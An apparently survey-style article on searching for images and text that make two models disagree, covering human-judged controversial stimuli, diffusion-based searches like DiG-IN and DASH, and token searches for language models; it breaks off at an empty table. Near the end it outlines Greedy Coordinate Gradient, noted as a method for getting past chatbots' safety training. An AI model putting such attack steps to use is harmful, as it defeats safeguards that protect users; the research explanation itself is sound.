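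The first experiment compared nine models trained on the MNIST digits. Thirty people saw 720 controversial images, 20 for each pair of models, and 100 ordinary test digits. They rated how likely each image was to contain each of the ten digits, on a five-point scale from 0% to 100%. The ratings did not have to add up to 100%, so a person could rate every digit 0%.

The second experiment used seven models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. Two groups of 30 people each saw 420 controversial images and 60 natural ones. The controversial images were generated separately for each group, and the two groups' results were almost identical.

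Golan and colleagues correlated each model's probabilities with each person's ratings and scored the model by the average correlation. No model can score 1, because people don't fully agree with one another. The realistic target is the noise ceiling, the highest score that this disagreement allows. Golan and colleagues set its lower bound by measuring how well the average of the other participants' ratings predicted each person's ratings.

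### Which models came closest

Most classifiers are discriminative, meaning they learn only to tell the classes apart. A generative classifier learns what images of each class look like and chooses the class that best accounts for a given image. One of the digit models, ABS ("analysis by synthesis"), is generative and has a separate variational autoencoder for each digit. Its generative approach reportedly doesn't scale to CIFAR-10, so the second experiment used JEM-20, a hybrid trained both to classify images and to model how likely they are.

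Both experiments also included adversarially trained networks, which are trained on adversarial examples so that small changes to an image don't change their answer. The table gives the correlations for ten of the sixteen models.

| Images | Model | Type | All images | Controversial | Natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Small VGG | Discriminative | 0.516 | 0.434 | 0.919 |
| Digits | Capsule Network | Discriminative | 0.541 | 0.439 | 0.921 |
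| Digits | Madry ℓ₂ | Adversarially trained | 0.623 | 0.565 | 0.887 |
| Digits | Gaussian KDE | Generative | 0.632 | 0.621 | 0.675 |
| Digits | ABS | Generative | 0.699 | 0.671 | 0.779 |
| Photographs | VGG-16 | Discriminative | 0.302 | 0.166 | 0.894 |
| Photographs | Wide-ResNet | Discriminative | 0.268 | 0.162 | 0.795 |
| Photographs | Engstrom ℓ∞ | Adversarially trained | 0.387 | 0.340 | 0.696 |
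| Photographs | Gaussian KDE | Generative | 0.114 | 0.080 | 0.133 |
| Photographs | JEM-20 | Hybrid | 0.434 | 0.351 | 0.827 |

ABS won on digits and JEM-20 on photographs, and no model reached the noise ceiling in either experiment.

The ranking changed when Golan and colleagues looked at natural images alone. ABS did worse than every discriminative model on natural digits, and VGG-16 overtook JEM-20 on natural photographs. The overall winner therefore depends on the mix of images. About 88% of the images in each experiment were controversial; if most of the digits had been natural, ABS might well have come near the bottom.

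On controversial photographs alone, JEM-20's lead over the adversarially trained networks was not statistically significant. Its lead over Wide-ResNet is more informative because the two have the same architecture. JEM-20's correlation on controversial images was more than twice Wide-ResNet's, although the two differ in how they process an image as well as in how they were trained.

In pilot runs of the photograph experiment, some people gave zero to every image that didn't look natural. Golan and colleagues then told participants that every image contained hints of at least one category, and offered a bonus for detecting the difficult ones. Some of the ratings may therefore be guesses about images in which people would otherwise have reported nothing.

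### Why pairs of ordinary classifiers gave meaningless images

The most important result for comparing two networks is that when Golan and colleagues paired two ordinary discriminative classifiers, the search usually produced patterns in which people could recognise nothing. One model confidently detected a 7 and the other a 3 in what looked like noise. The same thing happened with photographs.

When one of the two digit models was generative, or classified digits by how well it could reconstruct them, the image was almost always a recognisable digit, and it was the digit that this model detected. Pairs that included a network with ℓ₂ adversarial training produced images with only traces of digits, which tended to match that network's answer.

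This is probably because the two kinds of model constrain the search differently. To raise ABS's probability of a 7, the search has to produce an image that the autoencoder for 7s can reconstruct, which is more or less a 7. An ordinary classifier can become confident because of faint patterns that mean nothing to people. When one is paired with ABS, the search can produce a visible 7 and add a few such patterns to make the ordinary classifier label it a 3. When two ordinary classifiers are paired, nothing in the objective requires a visible digit. A good generative model therefore acts as an image prior without a separate one being added to the search.

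A generative model does have to be a good one. The Gaussian KDE, which compares an image pixel by pixel with stored training images, worked surprisingly well on digits but misclassified 61% of the CIFAR-10 test photographs. People mostly could not recognise the objects it detected in the controversial images.

Golan and colleagues tried several ways to improve the discriminative models. They trained one on digits and about four times as many non-digits, which were scrambled digits, letters and patches of photographs, so that it could learn to report when an image contained no digit. It still detected digits in meaningless images. Training a separate network for each digit didn't help, and neither did using features from a network trained on ordinary photographs.

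A meaningless image reveals an error in both models here, because each model judges separately whether each digit is present, and the correct answer is no for all ten. Kriegeskorte makes this point in the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models*, and adds that "we usually find that all our current models are wrong".

Such an image shows much less about how the two models differ in use. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, also consider it an indirect test of where a classifier places the boundary between categories, because training teaches it to separate the categories from one another, not from arbitrary patterns. Such images may also have helped the generative models in the ranking. Six of the nine digit models were discriminative, and 300 of the 720 controversial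 images came from pairs of them. A model could match people's judgments on many of those 300 images by detecting no digit.

Kriegeskorte concludes from this work that human vision combines fast discriminative recognition with generative computation. That may be true, but the experiments support it only modestly, because the adversarially trained networks came close to JEM-20 on controversial photographs. *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?*, a review of the wider evidence, also finds a hybrid possible, but concludes that many of the results cited for either side can be interpreted in more than one way.

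### Adversarial examples without a known answer

Golan and colleagues describe an adversarial example as a special case of a controversial stimulus, in which the correct label takes the place of one of the two models' answers. Searching for adversarial examples requires the correct label at every step, so attacks rely on the assumption that the label stays the same as long as the image changes very little. This assumption is unsafe for larger changes, because the altered image may show something else.

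A search for controversial stimuli doesn't need that assumption. As with DeepXplore, at least one of two incompatible answers must be wrong, and a person can decide which after the search ends. Each image needs judging only once, so researchers can use a slow or expensive judge, such as a panel of 30 people.

Golan and colleagues also use this to criticise the usual measure of robustness, which checks whether a network's answer stays the same within a small distance of each test image. A network can pass that check and still classify images further from the test images in ways that no person would.

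### Natural images that divide many models

One can also search a large collection of existing images for those on which models disagree, instead of synthesising new ones. Ma and colleagues did this for measures of image quality in *Group MAD Competition*. They made 94,880 distorted images from 4,744 photographs and automatically picked the pairs that best separated 16 measures. *I Am Going MAD* (2020) extended the method to classifiers, starting from a large set of unlabelled photographs. This set can be almost arbitrarily large because people need to judge only the few images selected.

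Cheung, Grant and colleagues (2024), in *Let's disagree to agree*, applied the idea to 1,355 vision models. They measured the agreement on image i as

pᵢ = (Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ² − n) / (n(n − 1))

where n is the number of models and Tᵢⱼ is the number that give answer j. This is simply the share of all pairs of models that give the same answer. If ten models split evenly between "cat" and "fox", it is (25 + 25 − 10)/90, or 0.44. If they give ten different answers, it is 0.

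They selected the 1,000 images on which models agreed least from each of two standard test sets, ImageNet and ObjectNet. Models at every level of accuracy agreed less on these images than on the full sets. Accurate models must agree to some extent, because they give the same answer whenever they are both correct, but even the best models disagreed on some ObjectNet images.

Cheung and colleagues prefer natural images because they produce natural behaviour, which is what researchers mostly want to compare with biological vision. Using natural images also avoids meaningless noise, but it can find only the disagreements that the image collection contains. Their measure is lowest when the models' answers are scattered over many classes, so it may favour images that are cluttered or hard for everyone over images that split the models into two confident groups.

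Golan and colleagues consider natural images necessary but not sufficient for testing whether a model works as people do. A flexible model trained on enough photographs can predict how people label new photographs without working as people do. Images unlike the training data are a harder test of what the model has learned.

### Disagreement compared with a simple change of contrast

Researchers can also use disagreement to choose what to train a model on. In *High-contrast "gaudy" images improve the training of deep neural network models* (2020), Cowley and Pillow wanted networks that predict how neurons in the visual cortex respond to pictures. Recording from real neurons is slow, so they assumed they could show only about 500 images a day for 30 days and looked for the most useful ones.

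In one of their methods, Cowley and Pillow trained 25 networks from different random starting weights and synthesised images on which the networks disagreed. At each of 20 steps, they picked two of the networks at random and changed the image to move their predictions apart. They made the changes through an image generator because changing the pixels directly produces adversarial examples.

They also trained on what they call gaudy images, made by taking a photograph and setting every colour value below the picture's average to 0 and every other value to 255. This much simpler method worked as well as training on the disagreement images, and sometimes better. The benefit came mainly from sharper edges, and changing only the 10% of pixels with the strongest edges was enough.

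The neurons in this study were simulated, and Cowley and Pillow were trying to train good models, not to tell two models apart, for which gaudy images might be useless. Still, few studies of disagreement search include an alternative that needs so little computation, and in this study it was at least as good.

### Experiments with more realistic images

Controversial stimuli are most useful when ordinary images can't separate the models. In *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026) compared six networks that had the same architecture but were trained on different tasks, such as identifying faces or classifying objects. In the study, 864 participants ranked pairs of faces by how different they looked.

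With randomly chosen synthetic faces seen from the front, no network predicted the human rankings significantly better than any other. With controversial pairs of the same kind of face, four of the networks did clearly better than the other two. With photorealistic faces, one network did better than all the others even on random pairs. The best network also varied with the kind of face, so a ranking of the networks from one set of controversial images may not hold for another.

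Reznik and colleagues returned to classifiers, this time with large photographs and four adversarially trained networks. In 2020, people had tended to agree with an adversarially trained network over an ordinary one, but images made to divide two adversarially trained networks had often been unrecognisable. To prevent that, Reznik and colleagues searched among the outputs of BigGAN, a network that generates photographs. They produced 1,008 images that each made two classifiers choose different categories, such as lion and race car. Sixty people then judged the images, choosing between the two categories the classifiers had chosen.

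On the images made to divide them, the four classifiers matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of the other participants matched 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The average for the four had to be about 50%, because the two classifiers being compared always gave opposite answers and exactly one of them matched the person, so the finding is that none of the four did much better than the others. In a simulation, a classifier with the category preferences of an average person scored about 86%, even on images designed to set it against another classifier.

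Classifiers that the search did not target give a fairer measure of the general gap between networks and people. Reznik and colleagues ran 17 other adversarially trained networks on the same images. These networks matched individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while two people matched each other 81.3% of the time. More robust networks were no closer to people. This makes sense because adversarial training controls a network's answers only near natural images, and the search could move further away. Every image was chosen because it divided two similar networks, so the 67.3% is not an estimate for ordinary photographs.

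All these experiments treat people as a single judge, which works only if people mostly agree. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for images on which people disagree. They used an image generator to make digits that two classifiers classified differently, or that one classifier was uncertain about. They then collected 116,715 judgments of 19,943 images from 246 people. People gave noticeably mixed answers for more than half of the images.

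The classifiers were poor at predicting which images would divide people. One classifier's uncertainty had a correlation of only 0.08 with the spread of human answers. Further training on the human answers raised the correlation to 0.74.

Wei and colleagues then tuned classifiers to individual people and ran the disagreement search on pairs of these classifiers to make digits that the two people would read differently. In a test with 18 people, the share of images that split a pair between the two intended digits rose by only about 3 percentage points over the earlier images. When an image split a pair, each person saw the digit intended for them about 12 percentage points more often.

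## Realistic images on which two classifiers disagree

When Golan and colleagues paired two ordinary classifiers, their search mostly produced patterns in which people couldn't recognise anything. A developer can't tell from such patterns which real photographs the two classifiers will label differently. Finding that out requires a stronger image prior, which restricts the search to images that look like photographs.

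### Why a search over pixels succeeds too easily

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, wanted pairs of classifiers that rely on different features, such as one that uses a digit's colour and one that uses its shape. They train the second network to fit the labelled data and to disagree with the first on a separate set of images. A disagreement search could supply those images. For two classes, 0 and 1, it starts from an image x and looks for a small change δ that maximises

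J(δ) = log[ f₀(x+δ)·g₁(x+δ) + f₁(x+δ)·g₀(x+δ) ]

The expression in brackets is the probability that the networks give different labels if each samples its label from its own probabilities.

The search worked on a toy problem with two input variables. According to Pagliardini and colleagues, it does not work for deep networks with complex inputs, because a tiny change to an input is nearly always enough to make the networks disagree. The search therefore finds a disagreement close to almost any photograph, whether or not the networks rely on different features. For their main experiments, the researchers took the separate images from existing datasets, such as unlabelled tissue slides from other hospitals.

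The number of pixels explains much of this. A 224 × 224 colour image consists of 150,528 numbers. Suppose the difference between two logits has an average slope of 0.01 with respect to each number. Changing one number by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, changes the difference by only 0.00004. Changing all of them by that amount, each in the direction that moves the difference the same way, changes it by about 5.9, which is often enough to overturn a confident answer. With only two inputs, the same step would change it by 0.00008.

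### Subtracting one network's logit from another's

Blurring the image a little between steps makes such fine patterns harder to build up. *Input Generation III* did this, and also shifted the image slightly, when it subtracted GoogLeNet's logit for a class from ResNet's, but the subtraction still hardly changed the image for most classes.

One possible reason is that faint patterns can lower GoogLeNet's logit without visibly changing the picture. The weighting may also have contributed. The code was meant to give GoogLeNet's logit twice the weight of ResNet's, but it doubled a constant that disappears from the gradient, so the two logits had equal weight.

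Another experiment on the page shows that a difference between two networks' visualisations may mean little. The image generated for "goldfinch" was a yellow and black bird with a dark face for ResNet, and a bird with reddish feathers for GoogLeNet. The experimenter fed GoogLeNet's image to ResNet and recorded all of ResNet's outputs. He then optimised fresh noise until ResNet's outputs came close to the recorded ones, and the result resembled GoogLeNet's reddish bird. So ResNet does respond to the features in GoogLeNet's image, even though maximising ResNet's "goldfinch" logit produces a different image.

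### DeepInversion: using what a network stores about its training images

Many image classifiers contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale the activations passing through them. During training, each of these layers keeps a running average of the mean and variance of every channel. Yin, Molchanov and colleagues (2019), in *Dreaming to Distill*, realised that these averages are a rough record of how training images look from inside the network. Their method, DeepInversion, optimises a batch of images from noise towards chosen classes and adds the penalty

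R(x) = Σₗ ‖μₗ(x) − μ̄ₗ‖ + Σₗ ‖σ²ₗ(x) − σ̄²ₗ‖

where μₗ and σ²ₗ are the means and variances that the new images produce at layer l, and the barred symbols are the stored averages. An image that reaches a high "cat" score through unusual activations now incurs a large penalty.

Yin and colleagues compared DeepInversion with a simpler method, which they call DeepDream, that penalises only roughness and large pixel values. They made images with ResNet-50 and tested other classifiers on them. ResNet-18 gave the intended label to 28.0% of the DeepDream images and 94.4% of the DeepInversion images. For VGG-11, the figures were 6.7% and 80.1%.

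The prior matters a lot when comparing networks. ResNet-50 gave every image its intended label, so with the weaker prior it disagreed with VGG-11 on 93% of the images, even though the objective did not reward disagreement. We therefore learn almost nothing about this particular pair from a disagreement on such an image. With the stronger prior, the two networks agree on most images, so a disagreement is more informative.

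A variant called Adaptive DeepInversion does reward disagreement between a trained teacher network and a student network still learning to imitate it. The search maximises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their outputs while keeping the teacher's answer correct, so it favours images that the teacher gets right and the student gets wrong. The student then trains on these images, and the search repeats to find new ones.

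In one experiment with the small CIFAR-10 photographs, a ResNet-34 teacher classified 95.4% of real images correctly. A ResNet-18 student trained only on synthetic images reached 30.0% with DeepDream images, 91.4% with DeepInversion images, and 93.3% when the search for images also rewarded disagreement between teacher and student. When both networks were VGG-11s, rewarding disagreement raised the student's accuracy from 84.2% to 90.8%. Training on the synthetic images improved the student's accuracy on real photographs, which is indirect evidence that the two kinds of image have something in common.

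Yin and colleagues wanted to train a student without the original data, not to describe how two finished networks differ. Their prior comes entirely from the teacher, so if the two networks had learned from different photographs, the search would favour images resembling the teacher's. The prior also needs batch normalisation, which many newer classifiers, including vision transformers, don't use. *When Model Knowledge meets Diffusion Model* (2025) uses the same stored averages to steer a text-to-image generator, but it does so to imitate one classifier's training data.

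### Searching with a generative adversarial network

A separate image generator can provide the prior instead. A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of a generator that turns random numbers into images and a second network trained to distinguish those images from real ones. Training the two against each other makes the generator's images more realistic.

Shriver and colleagues used a GAN to compare versions of a network in two ways. One, DiffNN1, draws random images from a trained generator and keeps those on which the versions disagree. This avoids most meaningless noise, but because the sampling is random, it will usually miss rare disagreements.

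DiffNN2 adds a penalty to the generator's training for every image on which the two versions agree. The search therefore adjusts the generator's weights rather than a single image, and the resulting generator can produce any number of images on which the versions are more likely to disagree. However, the penalty competes with the training objective of making images look realistic. The poster that presents the method shows examples, including an ImageNet one that one version labels "yellow lady's slipper", an orchid, and the other labels "hamster", but it gives no success rates.

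*DiffGAN* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) leaves the generator unchanged and searches over its random input numbers with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates in a population. The algorithm scores candidates separately on how far apart the two classifiers' outputs are and on how much the images differ from one another. The search needs no gradients, so it also works for commercial classifiers whose weights are secret.

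Aghababaeyan and colleagues compared DiffGAN with DRfuzz, a tool that modifies existing images, across eight pairs of classifiers and two datasets. With the same testing budget, DiffGAN found on average four times as many images on which the classifiers disagreed, and more of them were valid. The researchers then trained a model to predict which of the two classifiers to trust on a given image. The model was more accurate when trained on DiffGAN's images than on DRfuzz's.

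They left ordinary adversarial examples out of the comparison because these seldom make two similar models disagree. They cite an earlier experiment with handwritten digits in which only 18 of 10,000 adversarial examples did. This result doesn't contradict Pagliardini and colleagues, whose search maximised disagreement directly.

### How DiG-IN searches through a diffusion model

A GAN trained on digits can produce only digits. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, used Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model that learned from a huge collection of captioned pictures. It produces an image as follows:

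1. Draw random noise, z_T, in a compressed form of the image called a latent.
2. Convert the prompt into an array of numbers, C, known as the conditioning.
3. Use a denoising network to predict the noise in the latent, and remove some of it. Repeat this for a fixed number of steps (25 in the disagreement experiments).
4. Convert the final latent into pixels with a decoder.

At each step the denoising network makes one prediction using the prompt and one using the null text, ∅, which is the encoding of an empty prompt. The model combines them as

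ε̂ = ε(z_t, C) + w·[ε(z_t, C) − ε(z_t, ∅)]

where ε is the predicted noise. The constant w, which was 3 in these experiments, exaggerates whatever the prompt contributes.

DiG-IN optimises the starting noise and a separate copy of both C and ∅ for every step. The copies of C all begin as the encoding of "a photograph of a" followed by the name of a class, y. After optimisation they no longer have to correspond to any words, so the search can reach pictures that nobody would have thought to describe in a prompt. The objective is

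J = p_f(y|x) − p_g(y|x)

where x is the finished picture. This is the signed difference of class probabilities with λ = 1. Both classifiers usually recognise the class in the initial picture, so most of the improvement has to come from lowering g's confidence without losing f's.

The search needs the gradient of J with respect to the noise and the text encodings, which lie 25 denoising steps away from the picture. The gradient can get there because the sampling method, DDIM, is deterministic. Each step computes

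z_{t−1} = √α_{t−1} · ẑ₀ + √(1 − α_{t−1}) · ε̂,  where ẑ₀ = (z_t − √(1 − α_t) · ε̂) / √α_t

and the constants α set the noise level. The step estimates the clean latent ẑ₀, then puts back a smaller amount of the same predicted noise. It adds no fresh randomness, so the same inputs always give the same picture. Every operation has a derivative, and the chain rule therefore runs from the classifiers back through the decoder and all 25 steps.

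Keeping every intermediate result for backpropagation would take too much memory, so DiG-IN uses gradient checkpointing, which stores only some of the results and recomputes the others during the backward pass. The gradient is still exact but takes longer to compute.

Wei and colleagues avoided this long backward pass when they generated images of digits that two classifiers label differently. At each denoising step, they computed the gradient for the partly denoised image and used it to correct the next one. This takes less computation, but the classifiers have to classify images that still contain a lot of noise.

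DiG-IN produces realistic images because every change has to pass through a model that has learned to draw pictures and remove noise. The search is also limited to 15 optimisation steps. The realism doesn't come from having fewer numbers to adjust, since DiG-IN adjusts more than a search over pixels would. In Stable Diffusion, each text encoding contains 77 × 768 numbers, so 50 of them and the starting latent come to nearly three million, compared with 786,432 pixel values in a 512 × 512 image.

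Even so, the diffusion model doesn't completely rule out adversarial patterns. Before computing the gradient, Augustin and colleagues cut 16 random crops from the picture, add a little noise to each and average the results. In their example of turning one finch into another, this step concentrated the gradient on the bird instead of scattering it over the whole image.

### What DiG-IN found

The first comparison used two vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches. Both were the same size (ViT-S), but one had ordinary training and the other adversarial training. When the search favoured the adversarially trained network, objects kept their shapes but became smooth and cartoon-like, with little texture, and the ordinary network's confidence fell to zero. When it favoured the ordinary network, the images gained texture and their shapes changed considerably.

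Earlier studies had found that adversarially trained networks rely more on shape. The comparison is a useful test of the method because the search recovered this difference without any instruction to look for shape or texture.

The second comparison was between CLIP and ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs. CLIP has one network for images and one for text, trained so that a picture and its caption get similar encodings. It classified images zero-shot, meaning without further training, by choosing the class name whose encoding was closest to the image's. Augustin and colleagues searched for images that increased CLIP's confidence in a class and lowered ConvNeXt-B's. They then looked for similar real pictures in LAION-5B, a collection of billions of images from the web.

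| CLIP's answer | What the optimised image showed | Similar real images |
|---|---|---|
| Waffle iron | Waffles | Confirmed the error, but some waffles fooled ConvNeXt-B too |
| Steel arch bridge | A stone arch bridge | Many confirmed the error |
| Wooden spoon | A spoon on a wooden table | Many confirmed the error |
| Space bar | The words "space bar" in front of outer space | Few fitted the pattern |

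All four errors seem to come from the class names. CLIP responds to part of the name, or to its words separately, while ConvNeXt-B has learned from photographs of the objects. This explanation is plausible, and it suggests which other class names to check. Looking through ImageNet's photographs of keyboards would be unlikely to reveal the "space bar" error.

Replacing ConvNeXt-B with a ViT-B trained on ImageNet produced much the same images. The errors are therefore specific to CLIP, and the choice of the second network matters little as long as it classifies ImageNet's classes accurately.

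The third comparison set a ViT-B against ConvNeXt-B, both of which were trained on ImageNet. The differences were subtler:

- ConvNeXt-B labelled empty wine glasses "goblet", while ViT-B labelled them "red wine". ImageNet has no class for an empty wine glass, so both were wrong.
- For "vase", ViT-B favoured realistic pictures without blossoms, and ConvNeXt-B favoured paintings with prominent ones.
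- Only ConvNeXt-B recognised colourful shower curtains, and only ViT-B recognised grey ones.
- A close-up of a cat's face with large green eyes was a "tabby cat" only to ViT-B. A more distant view without visible eyes was one only to ConvNeXt-B.

These examples are harder to interpret than the CLIP errors because the two shower curtains could differ in many ways besides colour, and Augustin and colleagues describe checking only the CLIP comparison against real images. A simple follow-up would be to collect a few hundred photographs of grey and colourful shower curtains and count how often each network recognises them.

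### From striking examples to error rates

The search for real images shows that some of the errors also occur on images that Stable Diffusion did not generate, but not how often. The researchers wrote the search queries after seeing the optimised images, then looked for pictures that fitted. They also chose which classes to show, and four good examples could come from four attempts or from several hundred.

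The only rate given for the bridges comes from ImageNet's validation set, where CLIP labelled 14% of the viaduct photographs (seven of 50) "steel arch bridge". The sample is small, but these are ordinary test images that nobody selected for disagreement. Anyone who compared those two classes in the test set could have found the error, and the search was useful here because it showed which classes to compare.

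Augustin and colleagues did ask people to judge images from another use of DiG-IN, which edits a photograph until a classifier's prediction changes. Participants rated 76% of the edited images as realistic, compared with 40% for an earlier method. These ratings are weak evidence about the realism of the disagreement images, because the editing starts from a real photograph and is meant to preserve the background.

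The generator also limits what the search can find. Stable Diffusion is bad at hands and feet, and it may be unable to generate some objects at all. When DiG-IN was used to edit a photograph to show a Clumber spaniel, Stable Diffusion generated a person, and the optimisation never produced the dog. Augustin and colleagues write that they found no vulnerability that the search missed because Stable Diffusion could not generate a concept. But such a miss would be hard to notice, since there would be no image showing the vulnerability. It would be most likely with specialised images, such as medical scans or pictures of factory parts, which a general image generator may have learned little about.

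### When an optimised image is misleading

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) show in *Don't trust your eyes* that an optimised image can completely misrepresent a network. They added a small circuit to a classifier to detect whether an input is a natural image or a feature visualisation. An altered unit responds to feathers in natural images but to doughnuts in visualisations, so anyone who visualises the unit sees a doughnut. Altering the whole last layer this way only reduced the network's ImageNet accuracy from 69.1% to 68.7%.

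A disagreement search that starts from noise could find a large difference between that network and the original that almost never affects real photographs. The circuit depends on telling visualisations from natural images, which it did correctly 99.5% of the time. This should be harder with DiG-IN's images, which look much more like photographs, though a detector trained on Stable Diffusion's output might still be able to do it.

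Few developers would build such a circuit, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unmodified classifier, Inception-V1. They visualised each class and compared the activations these images produced with those produced by real photographs. If a visualisation of "cat" shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats. Through the first two thirds of the network, the activations for visualisations were about as similar to those for photographs of the same class as the activations for photographs of unrelated things were. The similarity increased only in the last third.

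That test used images made with the 2017 method of Olah and colleagues. Images from a diffusion model may well do better, and the same comparison would be easy to run on them. The comparison would be useful in any disagreement search, because it can reveal that the network's internal response to an image is unlike its response to a waffle, even though the image looks like a waffle to people.

The third argument is mathematical and applies however realistic the image is. An optimised image shows, at best, where a function is highest. Geirhos and colleagues prove that if nothing else is known about a neural network, knowing exactly where its maximum and minimum occur, and their values, does not guarantee a better prediction of its output on a new input than guessing the midpoint between those two values.

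The difference p_f(y|x) − p_g(y|x) is also such a function, with values between −1 and 1. Suppose a search in both directions finds one image that scores almost 1 and another that scores almost −1. If we predict the midpoint, 0, for a new photograph, we could be wrong by almost 1, which is no better than having no images. In practice people learn something from the images because they assume that the networks treat similar pictures similarly. That assumption is often reasonable, but it needs testing on other pictures.

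Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisation to explore, not to confirm, and always combining it with other methods, including real examples from a dataset. The CLIP comparison mostly follows this advice. The search suggested that CLIP confuses stone bridges with steel ones, and real photographs confirmed it.

### DASH: using optimised images to find real ones

Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *DASH*, turned the check against real images into an automatic procedure. They studied vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, and looked for images in which such a model reports an object that isn't there. The second network is an object detector, whose answer takes the place of a human label. For each object, the search minimises

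L = −log p_VLM("Yes") − log(1 − p_det(object))

The first term rewards images for which the vision-language model answers "yes" when asked whether it can see the object. The second penalises the detector's confidence that the object is present, which stops the search from simply adding the object to the image. The logarithms keep the gradient useful even if the probability of "yes" is close to zero at first, as it may be when the starting image doesn't contain the object.

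DASH replaces the 25 denoising steps with a diffusion model that needs only one, which makes the search much cheaper. For each of 380 objects, it proceeds as follows:

1. A language model writes 50 prompts for scenes that might be mistaken for the object.
2. The search turns each prompt into an optimised image.
3. DASH retrieves the 20 most similar real images from ReLAION-5B, a web collection, and keeps those for which the vision-language model answers "yes" and the detector finds nothing.
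4. For each image it keeps, it retrieves 50 more like it, applies the same test and groups the results into clusters.

Augustin and colleagues also ran the procedure without optimisation, using the 50 written prompts to retrieve the first real images. Comparing the two runs shows whether the optimisation adds anything.

| Vision-language model | Real images found from prompts | Real images found from optimised images |
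|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma | 99,300 | 221,700 |
| LLaVA-NeXT (Vicuna) | 162,400 | 252,000 |
| LLaVA-NeXT (Mistral) | 78,500 | 133,800 |

Optimisation increased the number of images by 55% to 123% and led to less predictable errors. The written prompts mostly found obvious associations, such as a fireboat for "water cannon", while the optimised images led to pictures of beads in which PaliGemma reported a leopard. Augustin and colleagues suggest this may be because "leopard beads" exist, although the beads pictured were of a different kind.

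Some of the increase may come from retrieving images with a picture instead of a sentence, since the comparison changes the type of query as well as adding optimisation. Retrieving with pictures generated from the same prompts without optimisation would separate the two effects. The totals are also not error rates, because DASH retrieves more images like each success. When the detector misses an object that is present, DASH counts a correct "yes" as an error. To reduce this risk, it discards an image even if the detector gives the object only a low confidence score.

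The images also misled seven other vision-language models, including the much larger Qwen2-VL-72B. Several models therefore share many of the errors, even though the search targeted one model at a time. To find what distinguishes one vision-language model from another, the search would have to replace the detector with the second model and look for pictures in which only one of the two detects the leopard.

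## Sentences that two language models rank in opposite order

Most of the searches described so far repeatedly follow the gradient to change an image slightly, for example by making a pixel 1/255 brighter. Comparing two language models needs a different kind of search because text can't be changed so slightly. There is no word halfway between "cat" and "dog", and a reader can see every word that changes.

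### Why gradient ascent doesn't work on words

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up each token's embedding, a long list of numbers, in a table. The network has a gradient with respect to the embeddings, so gradient ascent can adjust them as it adjusts pixels. But the adjusted embeddings almost never match those of real tokens. Each can be replaced with the nearest real token, but Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, point out that the resulting text may hardly activate the feature the search targeted.

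An experiment in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) shows that restricting the search to real tokens makes it less effective. The experiment searched for 20 tokens that would make a model answer in German when added to a prompt. When the search could use any embeddings, it succeeded on 97% of prompts with one small model and 93% with another, which was better than the search over real tokens.

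Trying every possible text is impractical, because a vocabulary of 29,157 words allows about 5 × 10³⁵ eight-word sequences. Changing one word at a time is more practical, because only about 233,000 sequences differ from a given eight-word sentence by one word. A search can score all of them, move to the best and repeat. This works for a tiny model but is very slow for a large one.

### Using the gradient to make a shortlist

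The gradient can still help by suggesting which replacements are worth trying. If f is the objective, the effect of replacing one token is roughly

f(new text) ≈ f(old text) + (e_new − e_old) · ∇f

where e_old and e_new are the embeddings of the old and new tokens, and ∇f is the gradient with respect to the embedding at that position. A single backward pass gives ∇f for every position, so it costs little more to estimate the effect of every possible replacement.

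The estimate assumes that f changes linearly between the two embeddings, so it can be badly wrong. Suppose that embeddings are single numbers, that f(x) = x − x², and that the current token is at 0. The gradient there is 1, so the estimate predicts that switching to a token at 3 would raise f by 3 and switching to a token at 0.5 would raise it by 0.5. Switching to the token at 3 actually lowers f by 6, while switching to the token at 0.5 raises it by 0.25.

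Search methods therefore use the gradient only to shortlist candidates, then test them by running the model. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) describes the best-known such method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023 as a way to get past chatbots' safety training. GCG picks a position at random, samples replacements from the shortlist, runs the model on each resulting text and keeps the best.

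### Evolutionary Prompt Optimization

A search over tokens usually returns nonsense, as an unrestricted search over images does. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) used GCG to find the answers that a reward model (a network that scores chatbots' answers) rates highest. Many of these answers were ungrammatical.

Thompson and colleagues' method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), adds a penalty for unlikely text:

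J(t) = f(t) − λ·H(t),  where H(t) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

Here f(t) is the response to maximise, such as the activation of one neuron, and H(t) is the cross-entropy of the n-token prompt t. The cross-entropy is low if a language model assigns high probability to each token given the ones before it. The penalty therefore favours prompts that resemble ordinary text, just as an image prior favours natural-looking images.

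The best value of λ varies a lot from one feature to another, so EPO searches with eight values at once, from 0.1 to 10:

1. Start with eight random prompts, each 12 tokens long.
2. For each prompt, use the gradient to shortlist 512 tokens for every position.
3. Make 32 copies of each prompt, and in each copy replace one token with a token from the shortlist.
4. Run the model on all 256 copies. For each value of λ, keep the copy with the highest J.
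5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 300 rounds. Every 30 rounds, discard all but one of the prompts, which helps the search to escape from dead ends.

The result is a range of prompts, from fairly natural ones that produce a weak response to gibberish that produces a strong one. In one test, Thompson and colleagues looked for prompts that would make the model Pythia-12B predict the token "dog", and banned prompts that contained the word. The table shows three of the results. Perplexity is e^H, so a lower number means more natural text.

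| Prompt | Logit of "dog" minus the highest other logit | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
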